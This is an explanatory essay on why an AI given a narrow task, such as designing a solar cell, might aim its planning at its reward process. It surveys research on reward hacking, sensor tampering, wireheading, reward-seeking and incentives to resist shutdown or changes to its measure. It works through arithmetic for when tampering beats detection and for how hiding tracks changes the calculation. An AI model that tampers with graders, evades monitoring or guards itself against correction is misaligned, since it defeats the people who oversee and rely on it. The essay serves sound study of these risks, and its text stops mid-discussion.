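# Why an AI set to a narrow technical task might turn its reasoning toward its own reward, and how to tell

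## The question and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by scoring what it does. A program or a person rates each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the system to make the kinds of attempts that scored well more likely. Engineers have long used it for programs that play games and steer robots, and since about 2024 they have used it on a large scale to train language models that write code and solve mathematical problems. The method shapes what a capable system does, which is a separate matter from what the system is aiming at. A capable system given one narrow technical problem could use its planning ability on the problem or on whatever scores its answers.

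The example used throughout is an AI that wants only to carry out a specific, narrow task, such as designing a better solar cell. It comes from *The technical alignment problem* (2022, revised 2026), an essay by Steven Byrnes on how hard it is to give an AI the motives its designers intended. Byrnes thinks such a system may be possible but does not claim to know how to build it.

Suppose a company's engineers train an AI on many design problems and then tell it to produce a solar cell that turns more sunlight into electricity than the cells now on sale. The AI submits each design as a file, and a simulation program estimates the design's efficiency, which is the share of light energy that comes out as electricity. The engineers build the most promising designs, test them under a lamp and enter the results in a log. A training program reads the log and keeps adjusting the AI while it works.

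### Three meanings of "motivated to solve the task"

Saying that this AI is motivated to design a better cell can mean that the engineers reward it for good cells, that they instruct it to produce one, or that it wants a good cell. Here, a system wants an outcome if it picks plans because they lead to that outcome and would pick other plans if they did not, whether or not it has feelings. Wanting is a fact about the AI itself, so the engineers can reward and instruct it without making it want a good cell.

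An agent can be rewarded for one thing and learn to pursue another. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) retells a well-known case in which trainers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right regardless of the coin. Nobody could have told this from its training scores, because running right and seeking the coin earned the same reward in every training level.

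An explicit instruction doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it, either. The same team, from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research and from OpenAI, gives an example in a shorter companion piece, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026). They asked a language model for a random odd number. The prompt also contained an apparently stray block of data describing a "grader" that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and returned 4. It was an intermediate version of OpenAI's o3, from a training run aimed at capabilities and without safety training. The team hand-picked the transcript, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

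Byrnes argues that understanding an intention is different from adopting it, so a smarter system might see what its designers meant and still not do it. He borrows a thought experiment from the blogger Scott Alexander, in which aliens arrive, prove that they created humanity, and explain that people were meant to have an urge to eat their children but lack it because of a mistake. People would understand the aliens and refuse the correction.

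The rewards don't settle the matter either, because many different wants fit any history of rewards. Byrnes points out that "I like it when reward arrives" always fits. A record of penalties for lying equally fits a dislike of lying and a dislike of getting caught. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an agent that has to work out from its rewards what pleased its designers may conclude that they were pleased by the sending of the reward itself, and that no observation can refute this. For the solar-cell AI, "make efficient cells" and "make high numbers appear in the log" both fit every entry so far, provided the log has been accurate. This doesn't mean that training will produce the want about numbers, but ruling it out takes something beyond the data, such as the way the system learns.

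### The parts of the system

The *reward* is the number that training uses to make the system more or less likely to repeat what it just did. In the example, it is the efficiency figure in the log. The *reward process* is everything that produces this number: the simulation program, the lamp and its light sensor, the engineers who type in results, and the log itself. The *grader* is whichever person, program or model does the scoring. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the *intended reward*, which would encourage the task the designers have in mind, from the *observed reward*, which is the number the process actually gives the agent. The company's intended reward would depend on how well a cell works on a roof, but the observed reward depends on what the log records.

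The AI's *policy* is the rule that turns its situation into an action. Its *world model* is its learned picture of how things work, which it uses to predict the results of its actions, for instance that a thinner absorbing layer will let more light pass through unused. Its *value function* is a learned estimate of how much reward a situation or plan will bring. *Planning* means imagining courses of action, predicting the result of each, and choosing among them based on those predictions.

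In the kind of AI that Byrnes has in mind, the value function plays the role of desires. The system thinks of a plan, the value function rates it, and the system keeps or drops the plan based on that rating. The rating is a guess based on past rewards, and the system acts on it even when it is wrong about the reward a new plan would bring. After a reward arrives, *credit assignment* determines which of the preceding thoughts, actions or events gets strengthened, and so what the value function will rate highly next time.

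Learning methods differ in how much of this machinery they build in. In *model-free* learning, the training procedure strengthens habits of action directly. If designs with a textured surface score well, the system becomes more likely to propose textured surfaces, and the procedure does not require it to work out why they score well. In *model-based* learning, the system learns a world model and uses it to choose designs. It imagines a textured surface, predicts the efficiency, rates the prediction and only then proposes the design. A model-based system can therefore choose something that it has never tried and that no past reward has strengthened, as long as its predictions cover that case.

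This distinction concerns the training method and is a poor guide to whether the finished system plans. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examined an agent that had learned a box-pushing puzzle by a model-free method. The researchers found patterns in the agent's internal state that encoded its upcoming moves. When they overwrote those patterns with a worse plan, the agent formed and carried out that plan, as one would expect if the patterns were real plans. So the company's use of a model-free algorithm does not show that its AI merely has habits.

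### Hacking, tampering, wireheading and seeking

Four terms for what can go wrong overlap in the literature, and writers draw the lines in different places.

*Reward hacking*, also called specification gaming, is scoring well in a way the designers did not intend. Suppose the simulation program mishandles very thin layers. Without changing the program, the AI submits a cell with a layer thinner than an atom, and the program computes a high efficiency for a cell nobody could build.

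*Reward tampering* is changing the reward process or its inputs. The test bench computes efficiency as electrical output divided by the light falling on the cell. If the AI runs the bench and shifts the light sensor's calibration so that it registers half the true light, a cell with an efficiency of 20 percent scores 40 percent, even though the scoring formula is unchanged. Everitt and colleagues distinguish this input tampering from tampering with the formula or its code, because a defence against one may not work against the other. They illustrate input tampering with a small grid world in which an agent earns reward for the diamonds it appears to have brought to a goal area, and can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens.

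*Wireheading* is the most direct form of tampering, in which the AI writes the highest possible score into the log without designing anything. The word comes from experiments in which rats stimulated their own brains through an electrode. Some authors use it more broadly. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) counts any manipulation of the measurement as wireheading and treats wireheading as a subset of reward hacking.

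Exploiting a flawed score and interfering with the scoring need different fixes. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike et al., 2018) notes that better scoring can in principle fix exploits like those of a flawed simulator, but treats whether this works in practice as an open question. A better simulator would not stop an AI that can edit the log from doing so.

*Reward-seeking* differs from the other terms because it describes why a model acts. Højmark and colleagues define it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and lets its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. Suppose the AI has two sound designs, one strange but promising and the other conventional, and it submits the conventional one because it believes the engineers mark down anything unfamiliar. This is reward-seeking because a different belief about the engineers would have led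 it to submit a different design, even though the cell works and the AI exploited no error and touched no sensor. Reward-seeking may be terminal, with approval as an end in itself, or instrumental, with approval as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification.

Reward hacking and reward-seeking do not imply each other. Højmark and colleagues give the example of a coding model that has picked up the habit of marking difficult tests as "skip". This is reward hacking, but the model may do it without thinking about a grader. Conversely, a reward-seeker can behave impeccably as long as it believes the grader rewards that.

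### A test with two options

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. For the company's AI, the choice would be between a perfect score for a cell that does not work and a score of zero for a cell that does. A reward optimizer would choose the perfect score, while a *task-motivated system*, which picks plans because they solve the task and would do so even without reward, would choose the working cell.

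Turner's definition looks only at choices, and he says explicitly that an agent can meet it without representing reward internally. Reward-seeking as Højmark and colleagues define it requires some representation of the grader. The two definitions can also disagree when the motive is instrumental. Imagine an AI that wants better solar cells and expects the engineers to retrain it after a score of zero. It might take the perfect score today so that it can design better cells later, and an observer who saw only that choice would wrongly conclude that it wanted the score itself. The test works cleanly when the score has no further consequences, but ordinary training almost never offers a choice between a good score and a good cell, because the two usually come together.

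Turner expects that trained systems will mostly not come to have reward as their main goal, but his definition is useful even if he is wrong.

### The worry in four steps

With these terms the worry about the solar-cell AI can take the form of an argument with four steps:

1. The planner is general. The ability that the AI uses to plan a cell also works on other subjects.
2. The AI's world model includes the reward process.
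3. The AI gives that process weight when it chooses between plans.
4. The AI has a usable route to the process.

The conclusion depends on every step, and each step can fail. Someone who gave each step an 80 percent chance, given the ones before it, would put the chance that all of them hold at about 41 percent. Each estimate has to take the earlier steps into account because the steps are not independent. For example, a more general planner will probably also have a fuller world model and find more routes.

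If the company uses a program that can only vary layer thicknesses and materials, the system lacks generality. It may still find the simulator's error by chance, but it cannot form a plan about an engineer. A language model that reads documentation, writes code and sends messages might be able to form one.

A system can score points in absurd ways even if its world model leaves out the reward process. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent learned to circle endlessly and crash into targets for points, and never finished the race. Højmark and colleagues do not count this as reward-seeking, because the agent had no awareness of its situation. They add that the boundary is blurred, since such awareness comes in degrees.

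Most of the disagreement is about weight. An AI could know exactly how the log works and still rate plans only by the cells they produce, much as an accountant can know how to falsify the books and have no interest in doing it. *Scoped reasoning* is planning that stays on the assigned task in this way and does not treat the reward process as something to influence. The weight could come from wanting reward itself, or from wanting solar cells, if a high score helps the AI get them.

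Everitt and colleagues define an agent as having an instrumental goal to bring about an event if it can cause the event and the event raises its observed reward. They draw causes and effects as a diagram with arrows. If no chain of arrows runs from the agent's decisions through the light sensor to the reward, the agent has no such goal regarding the sensor. A chain makes the goal possible but not certain. In the company's case, an AI that runs the test bench has a chain through the sensor's calibration, but an AI that only submits files does not. Reward-seeking requires much less than tampering, because the submitted design already gives the AI a route to the engineers' opinion.

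Africa and Ting work out what follows if the route is always open. Let rewards run from 0 to 1. One action always produces a measured reward of 1, and honest work produces at most *r*, which is less than 1. Each later step counts for a fraction γ of the step before it. An agent that manipulates at every step collects

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ).

An agent that does one step of honest work, and then has the best possible future, earns at most *r* + γ / (1 − γ). Manipulation earns at least 1 − *r* more, whatever the value of γ. The proof assumes that the agent maximises measured reward. That is the third step in its strongest form, so the proof does not apply to an AI whose goal is the cell.

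They also opened such a route for two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, by using each model's grade for its own work as its reward. With the Llama model on a summarising task, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed near 0.05. Under outside scoring, reward and accuracy were both near 0.20. Some of the gap was overconfidence. On summaries, self-grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.55 even when they did not count towards the reward, compared with about 0.92 when they did. The training method was model-free and required no plan, because it strengthened any high grade a model happened to give itself. With a route this short, ordinary learning can lead to manipulation without the first three steps. The four-step argument is about longer routes, such as the one through the light sensor, which a system would be unlikely to find by accident and would have to think of.

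## How planning for a bounded task can reach the reward process

The company asked its AI only for a more efficient solar cell, but the AI's plan can still involve the light sensor, the log or the engineers' opinion. The AI may plan this way because it wants the score, because it needs the score to get the cell, or because it is using the score to find out what the engineers want.

### Reward as end, means and evidence

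When an AI's final goal is reward, it plans to raise the number in the log, and designing cells is just one way to do that. Arbital's *Environmental goals* gives an example in which designers want an apricot on a plate, so they train an AI to want the sensory input that a real one would produce. They intend providing a real apricot to be the only effective way to get that input, but a sufficiently advanced AI has other ways, such as taking control of the sensor channel.

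When reward is only a means, the AI's goal is the cell itself. To get it built, the AI has to keep running until the design is finished, and the design has to pass on the test bench, because the factory builds only designs that do. Suppose the work takes 20 days and each day there is a 2 percent chance that the engineers cancel the project. The chance of finishing is then 0.98²⁰, or about 67 percent. If the AI can halve the daily risk, that chance rises to about 82 percent.

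*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) argues that this applies to any goal that takes time to reach. People's power to revoke the goal lowers the expected result, so the agent gains if they become less likely to use that power. The claim covers any way an AI might lower this risk, such as doing work that nobody wants to stop, making itself indispensable, or influencing what the engineers believe.

Clark restricts the claim to an agent that treats its goal and its own competence as settled, and so expects to learn nothing from an order to stop. If the solar-cell AI thinks the engineers may have spotted a flaw in its design, an order to stop is useful to it and the incentive can reverse. Clark also discusses an objection from the philosopher Gallow, who finds that randomly chosen desires produce only biases towards this kind of behaviour, and no bias towards self-preservation in particular. Clark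 replies that a shutdown on day 10 interferes with a goal that needs 20 days of operation, regardless of what randomly chosen desires tend to produce. That seems right, but Clark concedes that an incentive of unknown size isn't enough to make a prediction. For a short and uncontroversial project, the gain from managing the engineers could be smaller than the effort it takes.

When reward is evidence, the AI doesn't know exactly what the engineers mean by "better" and treats scores as clues. If designs with a lot of silver keep scoring lower than their efficiency would suggest, it may infer that cost matters. A conscientious contractor would do the same, but this can go wrong. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes an agent that shifts the evidence towards goals it can satisfy more easily. For instance, the AI might steer the engineers towards giving feedback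 that would lead it to conclude they want something simple.

Only an AI that wants reward for its own sake has a wireheader's motive, although all three could end up moving the same sensor. The motive affects which remedy works. If the engineers provide a bench that reliably passes good cells, an AI that needs a pass for a good cell loses its reason to tamper, but an AI that wants the score still has one.

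### Two planners and one subscript

The difference between wanting the score and wanting the cell can be put in simple mathematical form by comparing two planners with the same world model and the same skill. Each planner rates a plan by the states of the world *s* that it predicts would follow. The measure *M* is the rule that turns a state into a score. The measure can change over time, so *M*₀ is the one in force now, *M*₁ the one in force at the next step, and *M*₂ the one after that.

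The *reward planner* picks the plan with the highest expected sum of the rewards that will actually arrive, E[Σ *r*ₜ]:

E[ R(*s*₁; *M*₁) + R(*s*₂; *M*₂) + … ]

The *task planner* rates the same predicted states by the measure it has now:

E[ R(*s*₁; *M*₀) + R(*s*₂; *M*₀) + … ]

Suppose one available plan is to replace the scoring formula with a line that always returns 100. The plan changes *M*₁ and everything after it. With a 20 percent cell on the bench, the reward planner predicts a score of 100 and rates the plan highly. The task planner also predicts the rewritten formula and the entry of 100 in the log, but it rates the predicted world by the current formula, which gives 20. By that rating, the rewrite gains nothing and takes time that the planner could have used to work on the cell.

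Everitt and colleagues call the second design current-reward-function optimisation. They credit it to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who encountered the problem in 2007 while designing agents that could rewrite any part of their own code. In 2011, Daniel Dewey proposed a similar design, the *observation-utility maximiser*, which applies its own utility function to the observations it predicts instead of trying to get a high reward from an external source. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they act on, says that an advanced reward-maximising agent works against each attempt to stop it from wireheading, but that the problem vanishes with Dewey's design.

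An agent of Dewey's kind gains nothing by changing its measure, but *Embedded Agency* points out that it could still have a reason to drug the humans it serves, if that made its job easier. The measure can also be a poor one. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models a designer whose preferences are too complex to specify exactly, so the agent optimises a proxy. A task planner that currently measures success by the flawed simulator's output will submit the cell with a layer thinner than an atom, even with no incentive to tamper.

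Both planners are idealisations, and whether training yields a reward planner at all is a separate question.

### When tampering pays

Suppose an honest design passes the test with probability *p* = 0.7. Tampering with the sensor produces a pass with probability *q* = 0.95, unless the engineers catch it, which they do with probability *d* = 0.1. If they catch it, the AI earns nothing. A pass is worth 1. The reward planner compares *p* with *q*(1 − *d*) and tampers when

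*q*(1 − *d*) > *p*.

Here tampering is worth 0.855 and honest work is worth 0.7, so the reward planner tampers. If the engineers raise the chance of detection to 0.3, the value of tampering falls to 0.665 and the planner does the honest work. In both cases it chooses the option with the higher expected reward.

The break-even point is *d* = 1 − *p*/*q*. For an easy task with *p* = 0.9, a detection rate just above 5 percent is enough to deter the reward planner from cheating. The required rate rises to about 26 percent at *p* = 0.7 and about 79 percent for a hard task with *p* = 0.2. So monitoring that is ample for routine work can be far too weak for the difficult problems on which a company would most want help.

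Suppose that engineers who catch the AI tampering also take away future work that would have earned it *F* passes. Tampering then earns more passes on average than honest work only if *q*(1 − *d*) − *dF* > *p*. With *d* = 0.1 and *p* = 0.7, any *F* above 1.55 deters it. But if the AI lowers *d* to 0.01 by hiding its tracks better, the penalty has to exceed 24 passes. Everitt and colleagues doubt for a similar reason that isolating or encrypting the reward process will keep working indefinitely, since a capable enough agent may find a way around most defences.

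Whether the task planner tampers with the sensor depends on why honest designs fail. Suppose first that the bench is accurate, so the 30 percent that fail are all bad cells. Tampering doesn't improve a cell. If the planner tampers, a working cell reaches the factory only if the design is good and the tampering succeeds undetected, which has a probability of 0.7 × 0.855, or about 0.60. Honest testing gives 0.70, so the task planner leaves the sensor alone.

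Now suppose the AI is certain that its cell works and the bench wrongly fails good cells 30 percent of the time. The cell reaches the factory with probability 0.7 if the AI tests it honestly and 0.855 if it tampers with the test. The reward planner faced the same probabilities, so an AI that cares only about solar cells has the same reason to move the sensor. The AI may be wrong about its cell, in which case tampering removes the check that would have revealed the mistake.

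### The delusion box

The task planner's protection also depends on what its measure is about. In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau studied agents with a *delusion box*, a device between the agent and the world that replaces the agent's observations with whatever the agent has programmed. Such an agent can act on the world, change its own view of the world, or do both.

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, restates their argument for an agent that maximises reward. Let *P* be the probability that the agent assigns to the box existing, and let the box deliver the maximum reward of 1. Using it is then worth at least *P*. If the box exists and the agent ignores it, the agent earns its honest average, which is below 1; call it *a*. If no box exists, the agent can earn at most 1. Not using the box is therefore worth at most *aP* + (1 − *P*). Rearranged, using the box is certainly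 better once

*P* > 1 / (2 − *a*).

For an honest average of 0.7, the threshold is about 0.77. The agent can reach it by testing the box, since experiments can bring *P* as close to 1 as it likes. Hibbard remarks that Ring and Orseau's arguments are formal in style but are not complete proofs.

Ring and Orseau also considered agents that have no reward signal. They argue that an agent with a goal also uses the box if its observations determine whether the goal counts as reached. An agent that tries to predict its next observation correctly uses the box too. Only an agent that seeks knowledge, by preferring histories it had thought improbable, does not consistently choose the box.

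The goal-seeking agent is the most relevant case for the solar cell, because it shows that removing the reward signal does not by itself keep the planning on the task. If the AI's own fixed measure is "the sensor readings imply more than 25 percent", a plan to move the sensor scores well, so the measure has to refer to the cell itself.

Hibbard proposes computing utility in two steps. The agent first infers a model of the environment from its observations and its own actions, then applies the utility function to the modelled environment. The record of actions is essential because an AI that has a record of shifting the calibration will model a 20 percent cell under a sensor that reads half the light, and will rate the cell at 20 percent whatever the display shows.

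He proves the point for a very small world with three on/off variables. They follow a fixed cycle, except that at each step there is a 1 percent chance that one of them flips. The agent sees two of the variables and can overwrite what it sees with values it chooses. Its utility is 1 at each step where it correctly guesses the hidden third variable. Guessing without information would give it an average utility of 0.5 per step. The agent doesn't overwrite its view, because its model predicts that doing so would hide the random flips, making its guesses worse and its utility lower.

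Hibbard says that this is only an example and does not cover agents in general. The designer also has to specify in advance what the utility function should look for in a model the agent has not yet learned. "John Smith is healthy" works only if the finished model contains something that matches John Smith and something that matches his health. "Efficiency" might be easier to match, but an AI could still match it with the bench's reading, which has agreed with true efficiency in nearly every test.

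The agent in the proof also keeps its view accurate because it needs the information. Hibbard notes that in a perfectly predictable world, an agent that had learned the rules would not value further observation. Everitt and colleagues make the related point that a reward-maximising agent that shares a camera with its reward function loses information if it fools the camera. This deters it from doing so, but the deterrent disappears if the two have separate cameras. An AI that privately records the true light level can fool the bench and stay well informed.

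### Tracing the incentive

The arrow diagrams of Everitt and colleagues, known as causal influence diagrams, help designers look for such incentives before anyone builds the agent. In the diagram for an ordinary reward maximiser, two kinds of path lead from today's action to later reward. The AI can act through the state of the world, by designing a better cell that scores higher, or through the measure, by changing the formula so that the same cell scores higher. The designers want the agent to use only the path through the world.

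Current-reward-function optimisation removes the direct path through the measure, because the agent calculates every future reward with its present measure. But a longer path can remain, in which today's action affects tomorrow's measure, which determines what the agent will then try to do, and that affects the world. An agent that foresees this has a reason to keep its measure from changing, even though it has no interest in a higher score.

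The same authors illustrate this with another version of their grid world, in which the agent pushes rocks and diamonds into the goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the measure initially rewards rocks. If the agent passes the user's tile, the user corrects the measure. There are also tiles with which the agent can change the measure itself. They work out the best behaviour for three designs:

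| Design | Treatment of the measure | What it collects |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises the reward that arrives | Sets it to reward both objects | Rocks and diamonds |
| Uses its present measure and foresees that a new one would change its later choices | Avoids the user and the tiles | Rocks |
| Uses its present measure and plans as if it would keep it | Neither avoids the user nor changes the tiles | Diamonds |

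The agent in the middle row plans for a task, but the task is the wrong one. Suppose the company's measure counts only efficiency, and the engineers intend to add durability next month. This kind of agent predicts that it will soon be working on sturdier but less efficient cells, which are worse by its present measure. It therefore has a reason to stop the engineers from changing the measure, so its planning has reached the reward process even though it does not care about reward.

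The agent in the last row has no such reason because it plans without considering how a new measure would change its later choices. The drawback is that it also won't protect its measure against accidents, and it may start work that it later undoes. Whether an agent considers such changes may depend partly on its learning algorithm. Everitt and colleagues read earlier analyses as suggesting that some variants of SARSA, an algorithm that values an action by what the agent will do next, produce the agent that foresees changes. Q-learning, which values an action by the best next step on current estimates, may produce the agent that ignores them.

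These results assume, among other things, that the measure is *private*, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's own actions. That assumption fails at the solar-cell company, where the score also determines what the factory builds. The diagram therefore needs an arrow from the measure to the world, which creates a path from the AI's action through the measure to the factory's decision and then to the finished cells. This is the case of the certain AI and the faulty bench. So the theorem that a task planner has no reason to touch the measure does not apply when other people act on the score, as they usually do.

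### When the agent has to work out its goal

An agent that treats reward as evidence of its goal starts without a settled measure of success. Cohen and colleagues argue that a very capable agent of this kind, which cannot tell "the task was done" from "the signal was sent", ends up interfering with its reward.

The Decoder's article on the paper describes a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number, and the agent receives the reading as reward. Two hypotheses about the reward fit everything the agent has seen: the reward equals the number on the box, or it equals the number the camera sees. The agent can test which is right by holding a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If the box shows 0.3 at the time, the agent receives a reward of 1.

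This experiment and any like it would favour the camera hypothesis, because that hypothesis correctly describes how reward reaches the agent. Suppose the agent began 90 percent confident in the box hypothesis and 10 percent confident in the camera hypothesis, and gave a stray reading of 1 a 1 percent chance if the box hypothesis were true. After one trial, its confidence in the camera hypothesis would be 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01), or about 92 percent. The agent could also get such evidence by accident, as the solar-cell AI would if dust on the light sensor raised a score.

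If the agent's goal is whatever the reward has been tracking, it now has a reason to keep the paper in front of the camera. Cohen and colleagues need six assumptions to get from here to an agent that succeeds:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands what it can gain from learning more.
3. It has no strong initial bias against the hypothesis that the signal is the goal.
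4. An experiment that separates the two hypotheses costs it little.
5. With a rich enough set of actions, an agent can probably achieve anything that no theoretical argument rules out, and this includes control over its reward.
6. A very advanced agent will probably beat weaker opponents, such as the people trying to stop it, if winning is possible at all.

The opening pair describes an ideal reasoner. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, warn against reading too much into such results for practical agents, since a neural network updates on evidence much less perfectly. But they also expect agents to come closer to the ideal as they become more intelligent, so this objection is weaker for the very capable agents Cohen and colleagues are writing about.

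The assumption about bias is harder to settle. For the argument to hold, the AI's goal must be whatever best predicts its reward. The AI can have such a goal and still find it absurd, having read a great deal about laboratories, that the engineers built a test bench because they like to see numbers in a log. The engineers' intentions are one candidate cause of the reward, but they predict it inaccurately whenever the sensor is dusty.

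An agent could instead treat the engineers' intentions as fixed but unknown, and each score as evidence about them that may be unreliable. Everitt and colleagues analyse this design as *direct learning*. Under assumptions like those above, the agent's only reason to influence the scores is to make them more informative about what the user wants. A faked score gives it no such information, so it gains nothing by faking one. In the grid world, this agent visits the user as soon as it can and ignores any source of feedback it knows to be untrustworthy.

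The design's weak point is that the agent cannot learn how scores relate to intentions. It never observes the intentions, so the designers have to specify the relation themselves. If they leave out the possibility of corrupted scores, the agent will treat corrupted scores as genuine. *Embedded Agency* describes the same distinction in Dewey's terms. His agent can keep learning about its utility function, but it needs a human-specified starting point and must not treat the function as a black box whose output it tries to predict. The conclusion of Cohen and colleagues therefore applies most strongly to agents that have to learn what the reward means from the reward data alone.

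The assumption that an AI loses little by experimenting depends on who is watching. If the engineers shut the AI down the first time it covers a sensor, a single trial ends its chance of earning more reward. If dust covers the sensor instead, the AI can observe the effect on its reward without that risk.

Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* concedes that the assumption about control over the reward fails for an AI with only a restricted set of actions, but adds that internet access would make many complex actions available. It compares playing against such an agent with playing Go against AlphaGo. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because both sides in Go have the same moves, while the engineers own the building and the power supply. Their advantage shrinks as they hand more of the operation to the AI.

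One objection to the whole argument is that trained systems may not aim at reward or at what it tracks. An interviewer raised it with Cohen in the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. Whether the objection holds depends on how learning works. Cohen presents the conclusion as conditional. He asks whether researchers can design advanced agents that avoid the paper's assumptions, on the University of Oxford page *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*.

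### Why a bounded task need not bound the plan

A small task does not keep the plan small if the AI maximises the probability of success, because that probability never quite reaches 1. The company wants one cell above 25 percent by Friday, but even after designing it, the AI can still plan ways to make success more likely.

A modest target does not keep an AI's plan small unless something also limits its effort. Suppose the AI is 99 percent sure of its design. It could rerun the simulation, order a spare lamp, arrange backup power for the bench, or make sure that the one sceptical engineer is away on Friday. Each step might remove nine tenths of the remaining doubt, raising the probability to 0.999 and then to 0.9999. The gains shrink quickly (0.009, then 0.0009), but an AI that gives no weight to effort or side effects has a reason to take every step. If it subtracted 0.001 for each step,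 it would take the first and stop.

For a reward planner there is also the reward that comes after the task. Suppose the AI has gained control of the log and collects 1 at every step for as long as it keeps control. At each step there is a probability *h* that the engineers take the log back for good, and γ again discounts later steps. The value of its position is

1 / (1 − γ(1 − *h*)).

With γ = 0.99 and *h* = 0.01, this comes to about 50. If the AI can reduce *h* to 0.001, the value rises to about 91, a gain of about 41 steps of maximum reward, compared with 1 for an honest pass on the solar cell. The article in The Decoder likewise concludes, on a larger scale, that an agent that controls its reward can always use more energy to make that control a little safer, and that people need some of that energy to grow food.

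The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that even a chess-playing robot would resist being switched off and try to acquire resources unless its designers took special care. Chess programs had by then played for half a century without doing either, because their world models included nothing outside the board. An AI that runs a test bench and reads its own log knows much more about where its scores come from. How much it could gain by protecting them depends on how far into the future its reward extends. If the reward ends with the project, the AI has only the score for one cell at stake before Friday's test and no later reward to protect afterward.

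## How learning can make reward something the system wants, or fail to

The reward planner in the last section maximised reward because its designers wrote that goal into its formula. An AI that learns gets its goals from training updates. Whether it comes to want reward depends on what those updates change, which varies between learning methods.

### Turner's argument

*Reward is not the optimization target* starts from what reward does inside a training procedure. Turner has in mind *policy-gradient* methods, a model-free kind of training. The simplest of them, REINFORCE, changes the system's parameters θ by

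Δθ = α · *r* · ∇ log π(*a* | *s*).

Here π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the policy gave to the action it took, ∇ log π is the direction of change that raises this probability fastest, *r* is the reward and α is the learning rate. The reward only scales the step. Suppose the solar-cell AI is equally likely to propose a textured or a smooth surface, tries the textured one and gets a reward of 1. If one parameter controls the choice and the learning rate is 1, the probability of a textured surface rises from 50 to about 62 percent. This happens whether or not the AI sees the reward, and the formula doesn't add any thought about reward to the AI's reasoning.

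Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater" to remove its pleasant associations. He imagines a person who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. The robot is presumably processing information about trash as it does this, so training strengthens its tendency to recognise trash and pick it up. Later the robot learns that the button causes the updates. If it pressed the button itself, it would only become more likely to press it again. A robot that wants the trash put away has no reason to do this and some reason not to.

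Turner originally wrote in the essay that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. He withdrew this claim in November 2022 because it isn't true of policy-gradient methods in general, and he now says that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. He still thinks training can more easily build on reasoning the system already does than create a new kind, but that is a conjecture about neural networks and doesn't follow from the formula.

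Turner also describes how the argument could fail. If someone eats pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be, learning may strengthen that thought when the reward comes. So a lot depends on whether the system is thinking about reward early on. Some readers expect that it would be, and Turner replies that a robot working in a blue room could equally well think "if I put the trash away, the wall will be blue". This comparison seems too quick. Thinking about reward can help the robot choose an action because reward depends on what it does, whereas the wall is blue whatever it does.

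Another objection is that training selects for systems that get a lot of reward. Turner answers that evolution selected for genetic fitness but produced people who mostly want other things, so selecting for something doesn't guarantee a system that pursues it. And if the solar-cell AI earns reward exactly when it makes a good cell, selecting for reward selects just as strongly for making good cells.

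Theorems also show that some learning algorithms arrive at the policy with the highest possible reward. One of these, value iteration, keeps a table of how good each state is and repeatedly passes value back from each state to the states that lead to it. If a drug on the other side of the world gave an enormous reward, its value would eventually reach the learner's present location, and the learner would set off to get it. Turner points out that the theorems need conditions that do not hold outside small artificial problems. An agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself, and one that avoids dangerous actions can also avoid trying wireheading.

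### When the task and the reward come apart

The reply about good cells works only as long as the reward matches the task. In the comments on the essay, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that a system that understands the world well will tend to get more reward by choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, so training will favour the first policy over time. Incomplete exploration could leave the system wanting the task only if the reward matched task completion perfectly in practice, which he called an extremely strong condition. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, gave the example that an AI trained on human ratings can almost always do slightly better by working out what the rater will like.

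Byrnes took a middle position. He thought Turner should have claimed only that an agent won't *necessarily* try to maximise reward. He also doubted that a small advantage always wins, since training includes other pressures, such as regularisation, which penalises some solutions regardless of their reward. *Physics of RL*, an essay proposing simple models of how reward-seeking emerges, starts from the hypothesis that patterns of thought correlated with high reward will grow during training. On that view, it matters how large the advantage is and whether the pattern is present at the start.

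Another reply is that researchers might select for systems that want reward, even if no single update aims at it. They want reinforcement learning algorithms that produce high-scoring systems, and they drop the ones that don't. Turner thinks this pressure is probably too weak to produce systems that care about reward. Researchers mostly compare systems by their scores, and a system that wants to do the task scores the same as one that wants the reward unless the scoring has a flaw that only the second would look for.

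### Learners inside the network

In September 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient training, such as REINFORCE and the widely used PPO. He has since explained that he analysed only this case but thinks the lesson applies more widely. He makes an exception for systems that get most of their planning power from searching directly for high reward. AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, does this by definition.

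The writer Gwern argues that the claim fails even for model-free training, because such training can produce a network that itself learns from reward. His example is a choice between two levers, only one of which gives reward. A simple network trained with REINFORCE learns to choose the left lever if that lever has been giving reward. If the researchers stop training and swap the levers, the network keeps choosing left forever. Turner's description fits this network because it acquired a habit.

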